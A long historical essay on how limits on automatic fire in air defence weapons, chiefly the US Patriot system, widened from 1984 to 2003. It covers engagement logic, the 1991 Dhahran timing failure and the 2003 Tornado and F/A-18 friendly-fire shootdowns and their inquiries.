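# How limits on automatic fire in air defence weapons have widened after first deployment

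## How an air defence system decides to fire, and what limits it

Air defence weapons protect cities, bases, ships and armies in the field by shooting down aircraft, missiles and drones. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use such weapons. Because an attack can be over in minutes, computers do much of the work, and some of these weapons can choose a target and fire without a person ordering the shot. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a mode for this, as do the US Navy's Aegis system, which directs the missiles of cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships at close range.

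Commanders restrict these weapons' automatic fire to certain targets, places and periods, and specify who must watch and who may give permission. These conditions form a weapon's autonomy envelope. Armed forces set narrow envelopes at first, and several later widened.

Patriot is a good starting example because the Army released a detailed manual for its crews. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine steps and lists the computer's actions and the crew's options at each one. The manual predates Patriot's upgrades against ballistic missiles, and engineers have since rewritten the software. But the order of events has changed little. The U.S. Army (2020) sets out much the same sequence in its general doctrine for air and missile defence.

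### One engagement, from first echo to last check

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, which is the only part staffed during combat. Two operators sit at consoles in the station. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion command post with a similar pair of consoles coordinates up to six batteries.

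The radar searches its sector of sky automatically. Once it detects an object consistently, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and identity, and sends it to the battalion post for comparison with other batteries' tracks. The operators can shrink the search sector, delete a track or switch off the radar. The Army advises them not to change the sector, since any change can only reduce coverage.

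The system then classifies the object it has found, for example as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot system since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the radar does the classifying and people add outside information and context. Commanders have reason to set looser firing rules for ballistic missiles, which carry no crew and leave little time to respond. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, those looser rules apply to the aircraft.

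Identification is a separate judgement about whether the object is friendly or hostile. Patriot's computer makes this judgement by adding up points. A track gains points for keeping to an agreed safe corridor and loses them for entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds the computer turns the total into a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The Army fixed three sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war. Operators can replace the label with their own, but a correct coded reply from the aircraft automatically changes it back to friend.

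The coded reply is part of IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The air defence unit sends a radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with the right code. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is an enemy. In *FM 44-46*, another Army air defence manual, a correct reply in the coded Mode 4 marks a positive friend, a reply in Mode 3 marks a possible friend, and a wrong reply or silence means only "unknown". A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can therefore give the same result as an enemy bomber. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the newer Mode 5 among the improvements in a later Patriot software release.

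Whether the computer may fire depends on the label and on a standing order called the weapons control status. Higher headquarters sets this status for the battery's whole area, but planners can set a different one for particular blocks of airspace inside it. The Army recommends the strictest status over places where friendly aircraft refuel or patrol. If nobody selects a status, the system runs at "weapons tight".

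| Label on the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of any kind | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | No automatic fire |
| Unknown | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | Automatic fire allowed |
| Hostile | Manual fire only | Automatic fire allowed | Automatic fire allowed |

To shoot at a track that carries any friendly label, an operator must first relabel it hostile.

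The computer then ranks the remaining targets according to which defended sites each one threatens, how highly planners have rated those sites on a scale from 1 to 8, and how long the battery can wait before launching. The waiting time is the time the target needs to reach the site minus the time an interceptor needs to fly out. If a target is 50 seconds away and the interceptor needs 20, the battery has 30 seconds to launch. The computer recalculates the ranking every second, but the operator's screen keeps the old order until the operator presses a switch. A blinking track number is the only warning that the order has changed.

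An operator may have to press a button to fire at each target, or the system may fire by itself when the target at the top of its queue comes within good range. Automatic firing includes a review period, during which the crew can see the target in the queue. The battalion can set this period anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and at zero the operators are not guaranteed any time to object. Operators still have to make some judgements. For example, the computer will fire automatically even when it predicts that the target will go behind a hill before the interceptor arrives, so the Army wants the operator to delay such shots.

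Just before launch, the computer checks that no one has ordered a cease-fire and sends a final IFF challenge. A Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a reply in one of the less secure modes puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is out of action, the computer skips the challenge and proceeds.

The crew can still intervene after launch. According to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the control station steers the interceptor towards the target by radio, a seeker on board then picks the target up, and the radar keeps illuminating the target until the two meet. Operators can abort the missile in flight. In the 1987 design, they could also destroy every missile the battery had in the air by switching off the radar, but this wiped out all the battery's tracks as well. If nothing confirms a kill within a set delay, the computer records a miss and makes the target available for engagement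 again, so in automatic mode a second shot can follow without a new human order.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but fires only if an operator authorises it, which is called having the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it, which is called having the operator "on the loop". *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these management by consent and management by exception. US policy calls a weapon managed by exception an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

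Semi-automatic and automatic modes differ almost only in the launch decision. In both, the computer may already have classified, identified and ranked the target, so an operator in semi-automatic mode can approve a shot based on a label that no person has checked.

The argument for automatic mode is that it saves time. Bertuccelli gives rough figures for an engagement with a short-range ballistic missile that lands three to four minutes after launch: 20 seconds to detect it, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch, the likely impact point and the identity, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The right-hand column below replaces the crew's verification time with the review period of 0 to 30 seconds from the 1987 manual. This is only an illustration, since that setting dates from a version of Patriot built to fight aircraft.

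| Event (seconds after the enemy launch) | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the missile | 20 | 20 |
| Crew finishes verifying, or review period ends | 30–80 | 20–50 |
| Interceptor leaves the launcher | 50–100 | 40–70 |
| Enemy missile lands | 180–240 | 180–240 |

With early detection, even a slow crew launches its interceptor at least 80 seconds before impact. If no outside sensor gives warning and the battery's own radar picks up the faster missile only 100 seconds after its launch, 80 seconds remain. A crew that takes the full minute to verify uses all of them, because the launcher needs the other 20 seconds. An automatic launch with no review leaves a minute for the interceptor's flight. A saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than operators can handle one by one, leaves even less time for human review. At 10 seconds each, ten missiles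 would keep one crew busy for 100 seconds.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (2020), a Naval Postgraduate School project by Jones, Kress and colleagues, divided the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps of an engagement and simulated the results. It left the decision to people in the low-stress scenario, gave them computer assistance under moderate stress, and fully automated the decision under high stress. The argument about speed is hard to fault, but firing faster does not correct a wrong identification, and it removes the seconds in which someone might have noticed the error.

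Hawley also objects that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", or places where an operator can influence the engagement while it is happening. The 1987 manual describes many adjustable settings, from the weapons control status to the review period, but planners and crews choose nearly all of them beforehand. In the last seconds, the person at the console can do little more than stop the shot or let it go.

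### Six dimensions of the envelope

Six dimensions describe the autonomy envelope of any air defence weapon. Commanders can set each one narrowly or widely.

| Dimension | A narrow setting | A wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Ballistic missiles only | Anything labelled hostile or unknown |
| Surroundings | No friendly aircraft nearby | Airspace full of friendly and civil traffic |
| Duration of use | Minutes, during an attack | Around the clock |
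| Shots per human decision | One target for each approval | Every eligible target until the missiles run out |
| Operator's task | Approve each shot | Watch, and intervene if something looks wrong |
| Engagement authority | A senior commander | The crew at the weapon |

Knowing only that a battery was in automatic mode is not enough to judge the risk, because a narrow setting in one row can make up for a wide one in another. Automatic fire at ballistic missiles, day and night, endangers few friendly lives if no friendly aircraft fly nearby, while ten minutes of automatic fire at unknown tracks over a busy air base could endanger many.

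One human decision can lead to many shots. A 1987 battery had eight launchers with four missiles each, for a total of 32, and a full battalion had 192. In automatic mode, the system could in principle draw on all of them after a single human choice. Planners can set a threshold that reserves the last missiles for the most important targets. Even in semi-automatic mode, one approval may release more than one missile, because the U.S. Army's 2020 doctrine allows a battery to fire two interceptors at one target, either nearly together or at set intervals.

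Having an operator at the console does not guarantee human control. Bode and Watts argue that operators must also understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to err, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. Hawley, writing from inside the Army, similarly holds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This supports Bode and Watts's standard, which might otherwise be discounted because they advocate a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

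Engagement authority is the right, held at a stated level of command, to order or permit a shot. The Army's 2020 doctrine calls for holding it at the lowest possible level, and allows commanders to pass it down to the leaders of small missile teams when an air battle intensifies. The U.S. Air Force treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. Even when a distant headquarters has reserved the decision to fire, a battery may therefore need no further permission if it believes an anti-radiation missile is homing on its radar's emissions. That belief may come from the same software that recommends the shot.

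### Widening by design, by written order and by habit

Engineers can widen the limits on automatic fire by changing what the weapon can do, for instance with software that lets it engage a new class of target. Written orders or manuals can also widen them by permitting more than before. For example, moving a Patriot battery from weapons tight to weapons free adds every unknown track to the list of possible automatic targets without any change to the software.

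Limits on automatic fire can widen through habit, without new code or new orders. A crew switches to automatic mode for a raid and leaves it on afterwards, or operators who used to check each recommendation start approving them without checking. One cause is vigilance loss, the decline of attention over a long, uneventful watch. Hawley thinks people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Operators of a system that is nearly always right get little practice at spotting its errors, and a wrong label can look just like a correct one on the screen.

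Habit is also the hardest of the three to document. Specifications and orders survive in archives, but a crew's shift from checking recommendations to simply approving them shows up only in engagement logs, interviews and accident investigations. This shift can happen even in semi-automatic mode. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second or two is formally in the loop, but the weapon fires almost as it would in automatic mode.

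## Patriot from 1984 to 2003: how automatic mode became normal

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the Army told crews at the time not to use the automatic mode. By the Iraq war of 2003, in which Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, crews relied on it against ballistic missiles. Most of the steps in this change had a sensible reason.

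### An engagement logic from nuclear defence

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. This suited the task because friendly aircraft do not fly at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war letting a warhead through would have been far worse than wasting an interceptor.

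Patriot worked at much lower altitudes, among friendly and enemy aircraft, cruise missiles and civil traffic, where radar evidence is often ambiguous. Hawley calls the borrowed algorithms "brittle" in this setting, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases. For example, an operator might have heard that a damaged aircraft with a dead transponder was flying home, but the computer might still label it unknown unless someone intervened.

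The Army kept automatic mode partly because it already existed and partly because it might have been useful against a massed Soviet raid. Some in the Army wanted to make it the normal way to fight. Hawley, who worked on the early studies, says their results were evidence against this, at least for defence against conventional aircraft. He and two colleagues published one Patriot study in 1982, but it covered how to measure operators' performance on simulators. The evidence for the finding about automatic mode is mainly Hawley's own later summary.

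It is also unclear how long the 1984 guidance applied or where the Army issued it. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, which replaced an edition of June 1984, operators selected either mode according to their unit's standing procedures, which the unit could change. The ban may have lapsed by then, or the Army may have issued it separately, for instance in the classified manual on Patriot's performance.

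By this time, before Patriot's first war, the Army had fewer doubts about letting the computer identify aircraft. It preferred automatic identification even when a higher headquarters held the authority to identify targets, because it considered the computer faster, more reliable and more consistent than a person. Operators could then concentrate on special cases.

### A faster target

Engineers designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, they expected targets to fly at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected a battery to run in one place for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection.

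From 1988 the Army upgraded the system twice, as Patriot Advanced Capability 1 and 2, to give it a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. The Scud, the Soviet-designed missile that Iraq fired in 1991, flew at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour. It could cover 50 kilometres in about 30 seconds, compared with about 75 seconds for an aircraft at the top speed Patriot was originally designed to counter. Hawley, who has doubts about automatic mode, accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

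The upgrades therefore turned automatic mode from an emergency option into a practical requirement for part of Patriot's work. The Army's methods for checking whether people could do their part did not keep up. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of assessments under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it. The early assessments dealt mostly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied on questionnaires and interviews. Assessors used much the same approach after later upgrades, although the operator's job had gradually shifted from running the system to supervising it. Hawley includes his own profession among those who missed the change.

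### The first automatic engagements

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Scud missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes Patriot as fully automatic in both Gulf wars, with operators monitoring it. Crews had set the software to intercept ballistic missiles, so automatic fire covered a narrow range of targets.

That narrow setting protected friendly aircraft only as long as the computer could tell an aircraft from a missile. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of "close calls" with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode, though he says no crew shot one down. The reports are thin evidence, and the Army had few means of checking them. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and GAO found that American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because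 they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders on the batteries they controlled.

### Dhahran: a time limit that nobody had set

The Israeli recordings revealed a different problem. Patriot's computer measured time by counting tenths of a second from when the system started. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it converted the count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits for each number. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the losses add up to 0.34 seconds.

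The radar used the converted time to place its range gate, the small region of sky in which it looked for the missile's next echo. An error in time becomes an error in distance when multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which makes 0.3433 seconds equal to 687 metres. Against an aircraft at Mach 2 the gate would have moved only about a third as far. GAO calculated the drift for different running times:

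| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Can the radar track a Scud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Yes, but off centre |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | About the limit |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | No |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | No |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | No |

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software in Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The error grew steadily with time, so it would reach that limit after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not do this calculation, and assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

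Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so a crew that knew the 20-hour figure could have avoided the danger by restarting every 12 hours.

Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, did not have the figure. By 25 February it had been running for over 100 hours, five times the limit, so it had last started at about the time the warning went out. That day its radar looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the battery did not engage. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, a news report on the Army's findings.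 The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Unlike the close calls, this was a failure to fire. Semi-automatic mode would not have prevented it, because a crew can approve a shot only at a target that the system is tracking. But the failure shows how a limit on duration can disappear. The designers had assumed that batteries would run for short periods and move often. That assumption no longer held once the Army put batteries in fixed positions to guard cities, ports and airfields around the clock, but crews had no order or setting to alert them that they had gone past it. The Army treated the failure as a software defect, which it was, and afterwards ran an endurance test to look for other faults that might appear over long periods.

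### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

Dhahran was an undisputed miss, and critics soon questioned the rest of Patriot's record in the war. In April 1991, seven weeks after the ceasefire, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Did Patriot Missiles Work? Not So Well, Scientists Say". A year later Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a committee of the House of Representatives that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. The Army produced its own study of Patriot's effectiveness, which Postol and his colleague George Lewis reviewed in September 1992.

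The two sides argued for so long partly because of the missing recordings. Without them, analysts had to judge an encounter lasting a fraction of a second from indirect evidence. They also had to decide what counted as an interception. Patriot's 1991 interceptor exploded near its target, and a blast that damaged a Scud's body or knocked it off course could leave the warhead intact and people on the ground still in danger.

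Hawley's wording has become more cautious. In 2005 he and his colleagues wrote of Patriot's "success" against Iraqi missiles. In 2007 he wrote of its "seeming success", and in 2017 he declined to address the question and referred readers to the critics. The Army's belief matters more to the history of automatic mode than the true number of hits, because a crew has less reason to question a system it thinks has proved itself in battle. Hawley traces the Army's later trust in automatic mode to the confidence with which it left the war. If the critics were right, much of that trust rested on shots that had missed. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the software could recognise a friendly aircraft.

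### More trust, less experience

According to Hawley, the Army cut the experience level and training of Patriot crews after the war. Its personnel system tended to put inexperienced people at the consoles where crews make firing decisions. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army assessed crews on how well they performed them. Such drills work well for teaching crews to set up a radar or a launcher, but they are poor preparation for noticing that the computer has made a mistake.

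A series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes put tracks in the wrong class. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and looked for further technical remedies instead. Warnings about it did not reach crew training or operating procedures, so crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. When tests exposed problems in how people worked with the system, officials usually blamed them on training, to be dealt with later, and then mostly left them alone. Hawley sums up the attitude with words quoted from the 2003 investigations, including "trusting the system without question". His account of the 1990s therefore draws on official findings as well as his own memory, although he wrote it knowing the outcome.

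The conditions in which the Army expected to use Patriot also changed. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) focused on contingency operations, in which American forces deploy to a crisis abroad, and on Patriot's role in projecting land and air power. In such a campaign, the United States and its allies could expect to fly most of the aircraft. An aircraft that the computer mistook for a missile was therefore more likely to be friendly than it would have been during a Soviet raid.

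### Hawley's warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. He had read the research on how people supervise machines, including laboratory findings about misplaced trust, and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble by using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but "got nowhere". He then made his case in a paper that was not published until 2005.

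The published version refers to the 2003 war and to research from the intervening years, so it is not a reliable guide to what he wrote in 1992. Hawley (1994), a report on the same line of work, is better evidence. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, he warned that when tasks are handed to a computer, operators lose track of the situation, which makes them slow to notice problems, and lose the skills they would need to take over. He added that the military tended to train people for automated systems much as it had for the older manual ones.

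The report also criticised semi-automatic mode. Patriot's designers had kept operators involved by making them press keys and switches, but Hawley thought the machine could have done many of these tasks better. He compared this to an older practice of making operators write regular log entries, which they soon learned to do without thinking about what they wrote. He argued that human control had to mean more than "perfunctory participation". On this view, going back to semi-automatic mode would not by itself have made Patriot safe.

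Hawley wanted to keep automation, because he thought air defence left too little time for anything else, but to let crews divide the work between themselves and the computer in smaller pieces. For example, operators could identify tracks almost by hand, then leave the engagement to the computer. They could also use one mode for some tracks and another for the rest. In terms of the autonomy envelope, crews could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles while checking doubtful tracks themselves. Hawley also saw a risk in this, because operators who can choose among many modes may forget which one is on.

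Hawley's team had begun building a simulator to test these ideas, but the contract ended for lack of funds before they finished it, and the planned experiments were never run. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the project ended in late 1992, while the 1994 report covers work up to September 1993. The discrepancy is small, but his later account relies on his memory of conversations from 25 years earlier. The 1994 report supports his general concerns about automation but does not plainly warn against using Patriot in automatic mode.

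Hawley's 1992 paper went largely unread until 2004, when he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. A few days later, Hawley saw it on the desk of one of the inquiry's technical specialists, who asked whether he had really written it in 1992 and said it had predicted everything that happened.

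## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and their investigations

The officers who read Hawley's paper in 2004 had been investigating two shootdowns from the opening weeks of the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile killed the two airmen in a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado. On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed the American pilot of a Navy F/A-18. Between these dates an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

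The United States had sent up to 40 Patriot batteries to the war, and four allies had sent another 22. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described their task as stopping ballistic missiles. The batteries were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, though they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. Formally, the autonomy envelope therefore covered only missiles. Both aircraft ended up inside it because the software misclassified something on the screen.

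### The Tornado, 23 March

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London, the date most reports use), the pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet.

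A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and had the Tornado on its radar. As the jet descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed it as one, heading directly at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor killed both airmen instantly.

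The RAF board traced the wrong symbol to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Many flight paths therefore met the criteria, including that of a jet coming down to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq.

The criteria also treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile. Under the rules in the 1987 manual, a missing reply alone made a track unknown, and at weapons tight the computer could not fire at an unknown track. In 2003 a missing reply helped put the Tornado in a class of target that the crew could fire at without asking permission.

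The battery had few other ways to identify the target. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, which left only the encrypted Mode 4. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

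It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The RAF board described it as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its battalion. The board did not name the engagement mode, but it wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody pressed a button. The Defense Science Board called the operation of Patriot batteries in this war "largely automatic". The mode may have mattered less here than the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The RAF board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

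Estimates of how long the crew could have waited differ widely. The RAF board put the decision time at about one minute. FlightGlobal also reported less than a minute, and said the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley, in his 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory, put the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counted three minutes from the wrong classification to the destruction of the aircraft. That figure includes the interceptor's flight, so it could be consistent with the RAF's, but Hawley's is harder to reconcile with it. The difference matters because a crew has time to question a track in a minute but barely has time to read it in ten seconds. The RAF's figure deserves more weight, because its board reconstructed this event in detail, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing a new command post.

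### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar, 24 March

The next day an F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it, tracking it closely enough to guide a missile. According to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired an American AGM-88 anti-radiation missile. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), which quotes the Washington Post, adds that the battery had apparently prepared to fire and that the missile destroyed the battery's radar dish. Nobody was hurt.

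Less is public about this event than about the other two. News reports do not describe the battery's screens, its operating mode or how much time its crew had. A lock-on does not prove that a launch was coming, so the claim that the pilot's shot saved his life is a guess.

Accounts also differ on what the pilot thought he was shooting at. The Defense Science Board wrote that he took the battery for an enemy missile system. The National Interest's *Fact* presents the F-16's shot as a sign that Air Force pilots had lost patience with the Army, which implies that he knew the radar was the Army's. The article also quotes the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who found that more than a few allied crews had dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft for help after a Patriot radar locked on to them.

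The self-defence rule was meant to protect batteries from enemy anti-radiation missiles, but the one that hit a Patriot battery was American. Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer still classified and ranked tracks, but it could not fire until someone brought at least one launcher back to ready.

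In automatic mode, the computer fires when it has an eligible target and an available launcher. Standby made the launcher unavailable but left the target in the queue, so if a target was already waiting when the order came to make a launcher ready, the computer fired at once. Despite this flaw, standby must have looked like a simple and sensible fix, because it needed no new software, kept the speed of automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and put a person back between the computer and the launch.

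The standby measure had thus turned an order to ready launchers into an order to fire, with no change in wording. The battalion command post ordered launchers up or down, while the engagement mode was set at each battery. An officer who forgot which mode the batteries were in could therefore give the order without knowing its effect. The order also set no limit on targets, since a ready launcher could be used against any track that qualified.

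### The F/A-18, 2 April

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and his wingman were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission over Baghdad. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap in central Iraq, where a Patriot battalion was protecting American ground forces. Intelligence officers had warned that Iraq might hit the gap with chemical warheads.

An American radar aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, the Patriot system also tracked them but labelled them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the radar aircraft's friendly ones. A ballistic missile symbol then appeared.

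US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of what followed. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported it and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made people at both batteries and the command post more confident that the track was a missile.

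*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the best account of what the forward battery saw. Riggs, a television reporter who had lived with the battalion before the shootdown, relied on unnamed Army sources for the events of that night. They said the screen showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. According to them, the track did not look like any of the false tracks that crews had seen before.

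The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command post, then gave the order that Hawley quotes: "Bring your launchers to ready." Seconds later the forward battery, which was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, launched two PAC-3 interceptors, the newest type, which destroy a target by hitting it.

Accounts differ on whether the director meant to fire. Hawley thinks he only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The Washington Post, summarising Central Command, wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The Central Command passages in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report, fall somewhere between the two. According to these passages, the command post believed it had to launch quickly and ordered the battery to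 "launch status", but violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. Central Command's summary did not specify which procedures. On any of these readings, nobody examined the track between the order and the launch, so the second look that commanders had wanted did not take place.

The operators could open a page of further data on the track, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of an aircraft or of a missile. Riggs's sources said the interceptors launched before anyone could open it. CNA was more critical, and listed as errors that the operator did not look at the track data before giving the order and had not been following the information that identified the jets as friendly.

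The case of White's wingman suggests that a check could have worked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the same battalion was tracking the second F/A-18 as an unknown. According to Riggs, the symbol suddenly changed to a ballistic missile and the battery received orders to launch. Its officers had more time because the battery was further back, so they waited, looked at the flight data and held fire. The next day, while the forward battery was out of contact with the command post, its radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the display, and did nothing. In these accounts, which rest on one reporter's unnamed sources, crews from the same battalion with the same equipment caught the error when they had time or had learned to expect it.

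### Which object did the computer misread?

Central Command's summary says that the batteries and the command post mistook White's jet for a missile. CNA similarly says that the software classified the lead aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley instead says that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a missile that did not exist. On his account, the interceptors flew towards the false track, switched on their own seekers as they got close, found no missile and homed on the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

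Theodore Postol, the physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, worked out how such a false track could arise. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he describes two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminating the same aircraft. One radar picks up its own echo and, slightly later, the other's. In his example the delay is a tenth of a millisecond, in which radio waves travel 30 kilometres. Because a radar halves the distance to allow for the trip out and back, a ghost target appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. It is on the same line of sight, so it also appears to be higher. For some positions of aircraft and radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

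As the title says, this is a guess, but it fits several facts. Riggs's team had watched false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and an Army lessons report recorded the same trouble at a battery in Jordan. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes the defence analyst John Pike as saying that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Interference would also explain why several posts agreed, because batteries whose radars disturb each other may make the same mistake at the same moment more often than batteries that err for unrelated reasons. A second report would then add almost nothing to the first.

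One detail, however, favours CNA's account. Riggs's sources said the command post showed a ballistic missile and one unknown target, but there were two jets. If the missile had been a ghost, the screen should have shown three objects, unless the system had lost one of the aircraft. Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's account, briefed the Defense Science Board's investigators on Patriot's performance.

Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators had to reconstruct a Patriot engagement without recordings, as they had after 1991. The Defense Science Board conceded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

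### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command, the RAF, the Army, the Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory all examined the shootdowns. They agreed on most of the events but not on which one was the cause.

The US and British investigations disagreed most sharply about the Tornado's IFF. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command said the aircraft's transponder had failed, leading Patriot to misidentify it. The RAF board agreed that the IFF had a fault and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But it listed the fault as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the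 findings to Parliament, said the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft.

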